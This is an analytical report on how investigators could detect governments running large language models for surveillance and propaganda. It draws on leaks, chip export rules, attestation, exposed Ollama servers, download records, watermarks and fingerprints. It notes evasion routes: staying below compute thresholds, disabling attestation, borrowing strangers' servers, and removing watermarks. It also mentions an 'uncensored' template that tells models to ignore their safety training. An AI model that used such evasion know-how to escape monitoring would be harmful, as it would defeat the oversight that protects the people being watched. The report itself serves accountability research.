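Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor the internet. On September 11, 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages from the company and a partner laboratory became public, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. The files show that Geedge served governments in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian.

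Geedge's product sits directly in the path of internet traffic. According to *Exporting the Great Firewall*, operators can use it to monitor everyone's activity, set rules for a single user, and capture unencrypted web pages and passwords. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes minutes and progress reports that show Geedge's research teams exploring whether large language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing. The aim was to profile individuals whom the authorities considered "harmful" and to predict what they would do next, and with whom.

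The project had made little progress. In the 2024 documents, the researchers complain of "GPU limitations", meaning a shortage of the chips that run large models, then turn to knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as a web of links. Benson and Goldstein say the system's current capabilities are unclear and do not name the language models Geedge tried. They point out that a bad prediction can still hurt people, because the police may act on it.

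Researchers can run leaked source code to check what a system does, which they can't do with slides or tenders. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the firewall from the leaked files and ran it. They could see which kinds of traffic it can parse and how an operator writes a blocking rule, without relying on Geedge's marketing. The profiling research has no such test to support it.

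The security company S2W infers from timestamps that someone copied the files in late November 2024. S2W calls this a breach, which suggests a hacker, but an employee could also have copied them. Researchers and journalists then worked on the files for about nine months before the release. A summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, says that one group, InterSecLab, indexed and translated more than 100,000 documents.

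According to LatestLY's *China's Hydra-Style AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*, Geedge's researchers began building behavioural profiles in 2024. If so, someone took the files within a year of the start, and the public could read them within two. That is early for a leak, and the profiling system was apparently still a research project, so its potential targets had some time to prepare. GoLaxy's targets, by contrast, learned of its campaigns only after they were over.

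### Missing notices and missing countries

Buyers can withdraw a notice or never publish it. The army notices that Probasco and colleagues used are no longer online, and the study omits citations to individual documents because they are sensitive, so readers who want to check a quotation have to write to CSET. The data also excludes classified purchases, which may well include the most serious ones.

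Ohlberg writes that military and intelligence units typically do not disclose details of what they buy from the opinion-monitoring industry. This seems to conflict with CSET's finding that army notices were "strikingly explicit". The army probably publishes details when it wants bids from commercial companies it hasn't worked with before, and withholds them when it already has a supplier. Ohlberg finds some of the undisclosed information in the suppliers' own publicity. For example, TRS, a listed company in Beijing, names the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, among its customers.

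Publicity about these studies may encourage more secrecy. But there are many buyers, and a ministry in Beijing can hide its own purchases more easily than it can stop every town from publishing purchase notices for cameras. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Rinaldi and Mei, 2026) describes a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi Jinping has not unified, despite centralising political authority over it.

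Nearly all the evidence comes from China, partly because China has so many buyers and so many foreign researchers read their notices. We can infer little from this about how common AI-assisted repression is elsewhere, because a government that publishes no tenders and has had no leaks could be doing the same things unobserved.

The Geedge files do give some information about other countries. Benson and Goldstein list Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan among those that received Geedge's systems. According to Lantern, Geedge worked out how to block Psiphon, a popular anti-censorship tool, for Myanmar and then tested the same method for Ethiopia. A leak from one supplier can therefore expose several governments. But these exports were censorship equipment, and the files do not show that the four governments used language models.

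The closest example outside China of a government office using an open-weight model is the US personnel agency's use of Llama 2 to sort federal workers' emails. Reporters learned of it from internal materials within months of the emails, much as Goldstein learned of GoLaxy. The task was innocent compared with GoLaxy's, but the case shows that leaks in a country with a free press can expose a locally run model much faster than the Chinese leaks did.

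### What protects or deters insiders

Under China's criminal law, an employee who leaks state secrets to foreigners can face life in prison or, in the gravest cases, the death penalty, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret. Whoever leaked the GoLaxy files apparently did it over pay, so the operation might have stayed hidden if the company had paid better.

AI may also make leakers easier to catch. Probasco and colleagues found that the army had requested tools to recover deleted data from phones, detect VPN use, and provide "scoring of and early warning about personnel" based on the risky websites they had registered on. Many of these requests mention gambling and loans, which can expose a soldier to blackmail. The same tools could also catch an officer who used a VPN to send documents abroad.

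American law offers more protection but has large gaps. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a breach of the law or an abuse of authority. It can cover disclosures to the press if the information isn't classified and no statute forbids its release. An employee who revealed the use of Llama 2 at the personnel agency might struggle to show a reasonable belief in wrongdoing, because counting resignations is not obviously an abuse. Employees of federal contractors, who may know most about how a local model was set up, are protected if they go to Congress, an inspector general or certain other official bodies, but generally not if they go to a newspaper.

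Someone who sees a model misused on a classified network has fewer choices. They can lawfully tell an inspector general or, through the proper procedure, a congressional intelligence committee, but could face prosecution for telling a reporter. These channels work best when a colleague or commander is responsible, and are much less reliable when the president is, because a president can remove inspectors general. Donald Trump dismissed about 17 in one night in January 2025.

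Legal protection also becomes less useful as AI replaces the people who might rely on it. GoLaxy had nearly 1,000 employees, any of whom might have had a grievance and access to the files.

Publishing leaked files can expose the person who leaked them. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of GoLaxy documents that September so that others could check its reading of them. But GoLaxy could also look for the source by comparing those pages with its records of who had opened which file. Researchers can reduce this danger by stripping hidden data from the files and holding back pages that only a few employees could have seen, though outsiders then have less evidence to check.

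## Chip, cloud and data-centre checks as evidence of who runs large models

A police force that publishes no tenders and has no leaks still needs computers to run its model, and somebody sold or rented them. In principle, hardware records could show who is running large models when the developer no longer has usage logs. However, Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Local AI Governance* that most people who write about AI policy assume, often without saying so, that AI runs in data centres that regulators can find. That assumption works fairly well for training the biggest models but badly for using them, because surveillance and propaganda need surprisingly little hardware.

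### One model, one server

A computer normally holds all of a model's weights, or parameters, in fast memory while the model runs. It also needs working memory for the text it is processing:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Many models use two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, but anyone can round the parameters to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters then needs 500 GB plus working memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 GB, which leaves more than 600 GB for working memory. At 16 bits, the model would need 2,000 GB and a second server.

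### Reading a million people's messages

Suppose a security service wants a model of this size to read every message that a million people send. If each person sends 50 messages a day and a message averages 100 tokens, the model has to read 5 billion tokens a day, or about 58,000 a second.

DeepSeek published unusually complete figures in early 2025 for the service on which it ran its V3 and R1 models. Each server, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, read about 73,700 tokens a second. However, 56% of the tokens repeated text that the system had already processed and stored, so a server read only about 32,000 new tokens a second. Intercepted messages are nearly all new, so the security service would need:

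58,000 ÷ 32,000 ≈ 1.8 servers

Writing a 100-token note on each person every day would add less than a tenth of a server, so two servers are enough. DeepSeek's models have 671 billion parameters but use only 37 billion of them for each token, and the number used per token matters more for speed. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, uses 32 billion per token, so the estimate should be about right for it too.

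Two servers is probably too low an estimate. DeepSeek has exceptionally good engineers, and it gained efficiency by spreading each model over many servers. If a police contractor managed a fifth of DeepSeek's speed, the job would take about ten servers. Newer chips would reduce that number.

A server of this kind draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the whole system would draw 20 to 100 kilowatts, plus cooling. At $2 per chip per hour, the rental price DeepSeek used in its accounts, each server costs $384 a day. The security service would pay $280,000 to $1.4 million a year, or 28 cents to $1.40 for each person it watched.

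It could pay less by using a small model to filter messages for the large one. A model with 300 million parameters could read everything and pass on the 2% of messages that look political. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so at 58,000 tokens a second the small one would need 2 × 300 million × 58,000, or about 35 trillion operations a second. A good gaming card can manage that. The large model would then read only 100 million tokens a day, taking up less than a fifth of one server's time even at the contractor's slower speed. The filter would miss sarcasm and code words, but that may not matter to a service that mainly wants to frighten people.

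### Propaganda on a gaming card

A propaganda network about the size of CopyCop's might run 300 websites that each publish 20 articles a day. At 1,000 tokens an article, it would need to generate 6 million tokens a day, or about 69 a second.

An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 4 GB. A graphics card has to read all the parameters once to generate each token. A top gaming card can read about 1,000 GB a second from its memory, so it can generate at most 1,000 ÷ 4 = 250 tokens a second for a single article, and more in total if it generates several articles at once. One such card, which costs about $2,000 and draws roughly 450 watts, can therefore supply all 300 sites.

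A plotter who only wants help with decrees and timetables needs speed even less. Sokhansanj notes that people have run compressed versions of DeepSeek-R1 on high-end consumer hardware. Even at five tokens a second, such a machine could generate 50 pages in about two hours.

### Electricity as a signal

An average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts, so reading a million people's messages takes as much power as 17 to 80 homes. A police headquarters may well use more than that already. An electricity company looking for unusual new customers would find training centres much more easily. DeepSeek trained V3 for nearly two months on 2,048 chips, or 256 servers, which would draw about 2.6 megawatts at 10 kilowatts per server.

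The daily pattern of power use might help a little. A system that reads messages as they arrive would use more power when people are awake, whereas training uses power at a fairly steady rate day and night. But a bank's customer-service chatbot follows the same daily pattern, and the security service could save the messages and process them overnight. In many countries the state also owns the electricity company, which would hold the data on power use.

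### What American law would record

Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so American law has the best chance of creating a record of who uses them. Four measures come closest to creating one.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who tells whom | Size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer-identification rule, proposed in 2024 | Never in force | US cloud providers report their identity checks on foreign customers, and certain training runs, to the Commerce Department | None for identity checks; provisionally 10²⁶ operations for training |
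| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January; not law | Nobody yet, since it only lets Commerce write rules | None |
| Commerce's remote-access rule | In force since November 19 | Exporters and data centres apply to Commerce for a licence | About 760 H200 chips |
| Chip Security Act | Expected in the annual defence bill; not law | Depends on the method Commerce chooses | No minimum number of chips |

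The 2024 proposal would have been the most useful for identifying a foreign propaganda office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) that the proposal would help stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyber attacks. Providers would have had to keep track of all their customers and verify the identities of the foreign ones, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and make their foreign resellers comply, according to another firm, Arnold & Porter (2024). Someone abroad who rented a single server would have had to show who they were, even if the provider never looked at a prompt. A front company could still have passed, and an American customer would not have faced the same check.

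The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

Its other half, the duty to report large training runs, would not have covered surveillance. The duty rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ a second. Such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 chips as fast as the H200. The security service's model performs about 2 × 37 billion × 5 billion, or 3.7 × 10²⁰, operations a day. At that rate, it would take about 740 years to reach 10²⁶, and none of those operations would count because they are not training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

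### Renting chips from abroad

Existing export controls covered the sale of chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The House voted 369 to 22 to close this gap with the *Remote Access Security Act*, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The bill's text would let the Commerce Department control a foreigner's use of American chips over a network if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but the bill does not require cloud companies to report anything. The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

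In November, the Commerce Department issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate, amid suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had sold remote access to Chinese companies (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, which makes this the closest thing to a know-your-customer rule now in force. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

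BIS lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers, and the rule covers running models as well as training them. The difficulty is the threshold for what counts as significant, which is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so reaching the threshold takes about 760 H200s, or 95 servers.

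| Task | Hardware | Power without cooling | Share of the 12 million TPP line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 6,000 propaganda articles a day | 1 gaming card | About 0.5 kW | Under 0.1% |
| Reading a million people's messages, with a filter | 1 server and 1 gaming card | About 10 kW | 1% |
| Reading them all with the large model | 2 to 10 servers | 20 to 100 kW | 2% to 11% |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 256 servers | About 2.6 MW | 270% |

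A customer just below the threshold could read the unfiltered messages of 10 million to 50 million people. BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so a company can't stay below the threshold just by spreading one system over several buildings. But a surveillance programme is easy to divide by province, and unlinked provincial systems might each stay far below the threshold.

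The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse of their services, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A company that rents out bare machines might notice, for example, that a marketing firm pays for them from a police account. Under the bill, the company could report its suspicion but would not have to.

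### Locating a chip by its reply time

The Chip Security Act is meant to catch chip smuggling. It gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

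The bill would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a way to check whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, or "pings" that the chip answers.

To ping a chip, a computer at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 km away and can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make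 it arrive early without copying the key. The method is weak near borders because ordinary network delays could hide a short move, such as the roughly 150 km from Hanoi to China.

Nvidia's industry association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Still, his account is believable because measuring the reply time is simple, though keeping the key secret from someone who owns the chip is hard.

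Rehman (2026) identifies a more basic weakness of inspections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones, so an owner who knows the date could move chips before the inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound.

The bill was close to passing in early December. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed it among three chip bills likely to join the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed, Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. If the president signs the defence bill this month,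 Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the checks.

### Chips that escape the checks

Location checks would come too late for many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At two to ten servers per million people, reading the messages of all 1.4 billion people in China would take between 22,000 and 112,000 chips, or 5% to 25% of the smuggled total. China could probably run such a system on chips that the new checks will never cover.

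Older chips are also good enough. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020, and eight of the 80 GB version have 640 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The police could also use Chinese chips such as Huawei's, which American location checks would not cover.

China can also buy some chips legally. The US allows H200 exports to China case by case, and a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the final buyer to carry out "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese company would therefore be responsible for turning customers away, and it would find it difficult to refuse the police.

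No one keeps a worldwide list of who owns large numbers of AI chips. In March 2026 the US Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required exporters to get US approval before sending AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The approvals could have produced such a list, though only for new chips.

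Informants may provide better evidence than technical checks. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would reward and protect people who tell BIS about export violations. An engineer who reported smuggled chips in a police data centre would also reveal the data centre, even if BIS only wanted to know about the export violation.

### The same server in a hospital

Even if a regulator found the security service's servers, it would know only that someone owned 16 to 80 powerful chips. A hospital that summarises patient records might own as many, and so might a university or a bank. The regulator couldn't use purchase records to tell these owners apart, because they differ in the prompts they give their models.

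The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that social networks and online shops use to decide what to show people, because BIS considers them less dangerous. But a company that ranks posts by how likely a user is to enjoy them could use the same chips to rank users by how hostile they are to the government, and an inspector could not detect the change by counting chips.

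The task is even harder to find on rented hardware. Surveillance of a million people would have made up about one part in 8,000 of the traffic on the inference host Fireworks in August 2026.

Hardware records are more useful for confirming an existing suspicion, as Microsoft's business records were after reporters explained what Unit 8200 was storing. If a leaked document says a ministry reads everyone's messages with a large model, an invoice for ten servers makes the claim credible, while an invoice for one office computer would suggest that the ministry was relying on a filter or exaggerating.

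### Proving what a chip ran

Some researchers want chips that can prove what work they did. Nvidia has offered part of this, called attestation, since its H100 generation. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the hash, along with a random number from the person checking, using a secret key built in at the factory. With a similar feature in the server's main processor, this can show which program and which model file the server loaded.

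An auditor could use attestation to check a defence ministry's claim that it runs an unmodified public model. If the minister's team had fine-tuned the model for loyalty, its hash would be different, so the auditor would know it had changed, but not how. The hash doesn't cover what officials later type, so they could still load the approved model and ask it which officers would support a coup.

Attestation also works best when the machine's owner cooperates. Companies sell it mainly to reassure customers that a cloud provider can't read their data. A security service with its own servers has the physical access, technicians and time to attack it. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which they connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted the keys behind Intel's and AMD's attestation. They could then fake the evidence that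 Nvidia's version relies on. The service could also simply leave attestation switched off, since no law requires it.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the owner would have to show inspectors a record of the training that produced them. The scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. It remains a proposal, and it is designed to check training, which people who only run downloaded weights don't do.

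For inference, an inspector could instead ask the owner to log every request in a form that nobody can change later, then re-run a random sample on a trusted machine and check that the answers match. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. This would be a strong check on declared servers, but it would not detect undeclared ones. The inspector would also have to read some of the prompts to learn their purpose, and a security service would refuse this to protect its secrets.

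Location checks could be in use within a year or two. Researchers are still working out how to prove what a server did in a way that would hold up against an uncooperative owner.

### The government that keeps the register

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is reasonable if the ping reveals only a rough distance, since a government can learn almost nothing about a chip's user from knowing that the chip is in Malaysia. An investigator would want a register that links each chip to a named owner, but that would be much more sensitive.

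A register intrudes on more people's privacy as its threshold falls. One that starts at 95 servers would mostly list large companies, but it would miss the surveillance system. If it started at one server, it would include the system along with universities, hospitals and some newspapers. To find a network like CopyCop, the government would have to register gaming cards, which would put millions of people who play games on the list. Sokhansanj points out that local AI also protects activists from surveillance. A president who wanted to silence the press could use the register to find newsrooms that have their own AI servers.

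The same president would have little trouble keeping the security service off the list. Most governments exempt their own secret work from public registers, and an official planning a coup won't volunteer for inspection. The president would have less control over a foreign government, and American export licences give Washington some view of what other governments buy. But because BIS exists to serve American security and foreign policy, it has good reasons to check whether Chinese police are using a Malaysian data centre, and fewer reasons to ask what a friendly government does with chips it bought legally.

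The biggest gap is in the United States. The 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers, the Remote Access Security Act covers foreign users, the November rule covers companies from a list of countries, and the Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad. An American agency that buys ten servers from an American company and downloads an open-weight model falls outside all four. Congress could close much of this gap without new chip technology by requiring agencies to give inspectors general and the relevant committees a list of the AI servers they own and the models on them. An agency could lie on the list, but investigators could subpoena the purchase orders, the supplier's invoices and the staff who installed the machines.

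## Exposed servers, download records, watermarks and model fingerprints

An operator who hides the purchase of a server may still leave traces of the model running on it. The server may accept requests from strangers on the internet, the website that supplied the weights may keep a record of the download, and text the operator publishes from the model may contain a pattern that points to that particular model. Most of these traces can identify a model but not the person using it. An operator who keeps the server off the internet leaves few of them.

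### Servers open to the internet

Ollama, the program that appeared in both John Mark Dougan's script and the Chinese surveillance tool of 2025, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Someone might do this to reach their model from a laptop, forgetting that everyone else can then reach it too. Other self-hosting programs often have insecure default settings, according to *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025). Anyone can find the exposed machines with search engines for internet-connected devices.

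SentinelLABS, the security company SentinelOne's research group, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, scanned for open Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded which models each server offered and what those models could do. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers in 130 countries. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). The Hacker News (2026) lists Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and Britain as the other countries with the most servers.

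Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. Most of the models were small enough to run on a gaming graphics card, and 72% of the compressed and uncompressed formats that SentinelLABS saw used 4 bits per parameter. CopyCop probably used a Llama model, but tens of thousands of other people use them too, so finding Llama on a server is almost no evidence about its owner.

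Many of the servers were online only some of the time, so the number online at any moment is much smaller than 175,108. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, while the most persistent 13%, about 23,000 servers, produced 76% of its observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted 21,100 open Ollama servers on a single day.

Even the count of 21,100 was too high. More than half of those hosts were in one Amazon network, and many of them seemed to be running 49 or more services, which real servers rarely do. Censys suspected they were honeypots, fake servers that security teams set up to attract and study attackers. Removing hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Censys then sent two harmless questions to each remaining host, and only about 1,500 answered either one. SentinelLABS does not say whether it removed honeypots from its own total.

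Exposure has probably grown since. By mid-2026, Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 the previous October. The count includes many programs besides Ollama.

### What counted as harmful

SentinelLABS and Censys could read the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed. Carrier Management reports that they judged that 7.5% of that quarter "could potentially enable harmful activity", which is about 2% of all the models observed. The possible harms included hacking, harassment, scams and theft of personal data.

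This figure measures what the instructions would permit. The researchers did not see what anyone asked the models to do, so they could not count actual misuse. An instruction to write abusive messages might come from a troll farm, or from a company that needs examples to train an abuse filter.

In a narrower count that required less judgment, SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers using a standard "uncensored" template, which tells the model to ignore its safety training. That is about 0.1% of the total, though the true number must be higher because most system prompts were hidden. The template doesn't reveal a user's purpose, since a crime novelist might want it as well as a propagandist.

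A system prompt could be strong evidence of repression. If an investigator found a prompt on a server in a provincial capital instructing a model to rank citizens' posts by hostility to the government, the investigator would know the task, the model and roughly where the machine was. Neither account of the study mentions an instruction like this.

### Why a scan misses a careful government

A scanner finds a server by sending it a message and waiting for a reply. It can't find a security service's server on an isolated network, because the message never arrives. It also misses anyone who runs Ollama with its default settings, as most people probably do. The study therefore surveys careless operators and can't show how many careful ones there are.

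Only 0.07% of the running models that Censys measured on exposed servers took up 500 GB or more, which is what a trillion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. A police force using such a model to read a million people's messages would look very unusual in this data, but it would appear there only if it made the basic mistake of leaving its server exposed to the internet.

People with something to hide do make such mistakes. Recorded Future could see the login page on Dougan's DarkPulsar site because someone had left it open to the internet. But the page was significant because the site had known links to Dougan, and at an unfamiliar address it would have been one of thousands of login pages.

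A scan reveals only a server's internet address and the model it runs. Identifying who is behind the address usually requires help from the company that provides the connection, which often requires a court order. SentinelLABS could not even classify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

Open servers also let people avoid a developer's monitoring by using a stranger's model. SentinelLABS warns that spammers and propagandists can run their work on an exposed server for free while its owner pays for the electricity. About 5,000 of the servers combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%. A network the size of CopyCop would need only a few of them to write its articles, and an investigator who traced the text to its source would find an innocent hobbyist. Using a stranger's server is risky for anything secret, though, because the owner could be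 keeping logs or the server could be a honeypot.

### What a download record shows

Most people get open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Its public pages show how often people download a model and which modified versions others have uploaded. In early September 2026, soon after Z.AI released GLM-5.3's weights, the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month and linked to 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

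Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files, often a small configuration file, so 410,074 downloads doesn't mean 410,074 people had the model. The count includes requests that retrieve only information about a file, not the file itself. A program that checks for updates every hour could add 24 downloads a day. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 377 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, so relatively few of those downloads can have led to someone running the full model.

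Publishers can buy more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes an add-on for large customers that gives them a log of individual requests, with the time, country, region or city, and software used. The log lists each user as a code derived from their account or, if they weren't logged in, from their internet address. The publisher can't reverse the code, so it could see that the same account in Moscow downloaded three models in a week, but not whose account it was. Hugging Face could presumably look up the account, though the owner might have registered it with a throwaway email address and connected through a VPN.

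Even if Hugging Face identified the person who downloaded the weights, that person might be a contractor who installs models for a dozen customers, including a police force. The contractor can copy the file to a portable drive and carry it into a building with no internet connection, and the police can pass it on to every station in the province. None of these copies creates another download record. The police could also get the file from another site, such as China's ModelScope, or from a colleague.

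A download record can appear months before anyone uses the model, but it is nearly useless as a warning because a hospital's download looks the same as a secret police force's. Publishers can use these records to see trends, such as growing demand in one country. The records could identify a person only if Hugging Face cooperated with an investigator who already had a suspect.

Modified versions are slightly easier to trace, because somebody has to upload them from an account. If a version without refusals becomes popular, Hugging Face can see who published it and take it down. But investigators are rarely looking for the publisher. Dougan, for example, probably used an uncensored Llama made by somebody else. Casper and colleagues add that sites hosting huge numbers of models struggle to find the ones that break their rules.

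### What a rental company adds

An inference host that offers fine-tuning can learn what its customers want a model to do, in addition to seeing their accounts and prompts. Thinking Machines, an American AI company that released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026, runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Customers train models with their own data and methods, while the weights stay on the company's machines. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the provider of such a service can monitor use, maintain safeguards and cut a customer off.

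A security service that trained a model on Tinker to recognise dissidents would have to upload labelled examples of dissidents' posts. Those files would show its purpose more clearly than most prompts. The host could therefore identify the customer and the project, perhaps weeks before the system was in use. A security service with its own server and a competent engineer can do the same training without sending the files to a host.

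### How someone detects a watermark

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds to a model's output. A language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token. In the best-known scheme, the software uses a secret key to divide all possible tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, differently at each step, and makes the model more likely to pick green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens, which should make up about half of ordinary text and more of watermarked text.

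If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T* / 2)

An article of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones by chance. If it contains 140, then z = 40 ÷ 7.1, or about 5.7, which is far too high to be luck. The table uses assumed rates of 70% green tokens in watermarked text and 60% after rewording.

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | Chance that ordinary text scores this high |
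|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short comment | 20 | 10 | 14 | About 6% |
| One article | 200 | 100 | 140 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| The same article, reworded | 200 | 100 | 120 | About 0.3% |
| Five reworded articles together | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | Less than 1 in a billion |

A detector would work well on CopyCop's articles but badly on the insults that Chinese police operators posted. A social network that checked a million ordinary comments of 20 tokens each would wrongly flag about 58,000. Testing 50 comments together as one text would be much more reliable, but the network would first need a reason to group them, such as that they came from 50 accounts created on the same day.

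Experiments support the general pattern. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who devised the green-and-red scheme, tested it on text that people had thoroughly reworded. They needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, which is the length of a short news article or 40 of the comments in the table.

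### Watermarks when the user has the weights

On a closed service, the developer runs the watermarking software. Someone who has the weights can run the model with software that leaves the watermark out, so researchers have tried to build watermarks into the weights. One approach adds a faint pattern of noise to the parameters, and the pattern shows up in the text the model generates.

These built-in watermarks are fragile. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which ordinary changes, such as compressing or fine-tuning the model, could make current watermarks undetectable. A watermark could therefore be lost even if nobody is trying to remove it. Most of the exposed Ollama servers ran compressed models, presumably just to fit them in memory. Some newer results are more encouraging. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, December 2025) describes a watermark in the weights that remained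 detectable after paraphrasing and some fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard test for the combinations of changes that happen in practice, such as compression followed by fine-tuning, and a court would want to know the error rate for those combinations.

For now, the bigger problem is that few developers seem to use watermarks or other methods of tracing their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of any such method. A developer may use a watermark without saying so, but a secret watermark helps an outside investigator only if the developer agrees to run the test.

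A successful test would identify the model that wrote a text, but not who ran the model or whether they ran it locally. A rented copy of the same weights would leave the same pattern.

### Fingerprints for a model and its descendants

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's behavior or weights that identifies the model or others made from it. A developer can plant one by training the model to give particular answers to secret questions that nobody would ask by accident.

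For example, suppose a developer trains a model to give planted answers to ten questions, each an answer that an unrelated model would give once in a thousand tries. Someone then fine-tunes the model, and seven of the ten answers disappear. An unrelated model would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving at least three of the planted answers, so the three that survive are still strong evidence that the model derives from the developer's.

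The investigator has to be able to send prompts to the model, though. That might be possible with a public chatbot, a seized computer or one of the exposed servers, although prompting a model on a stranger's machine without permission may be illegal. An investigator can't prompt a model used by a propaganda office that publishes only articles.

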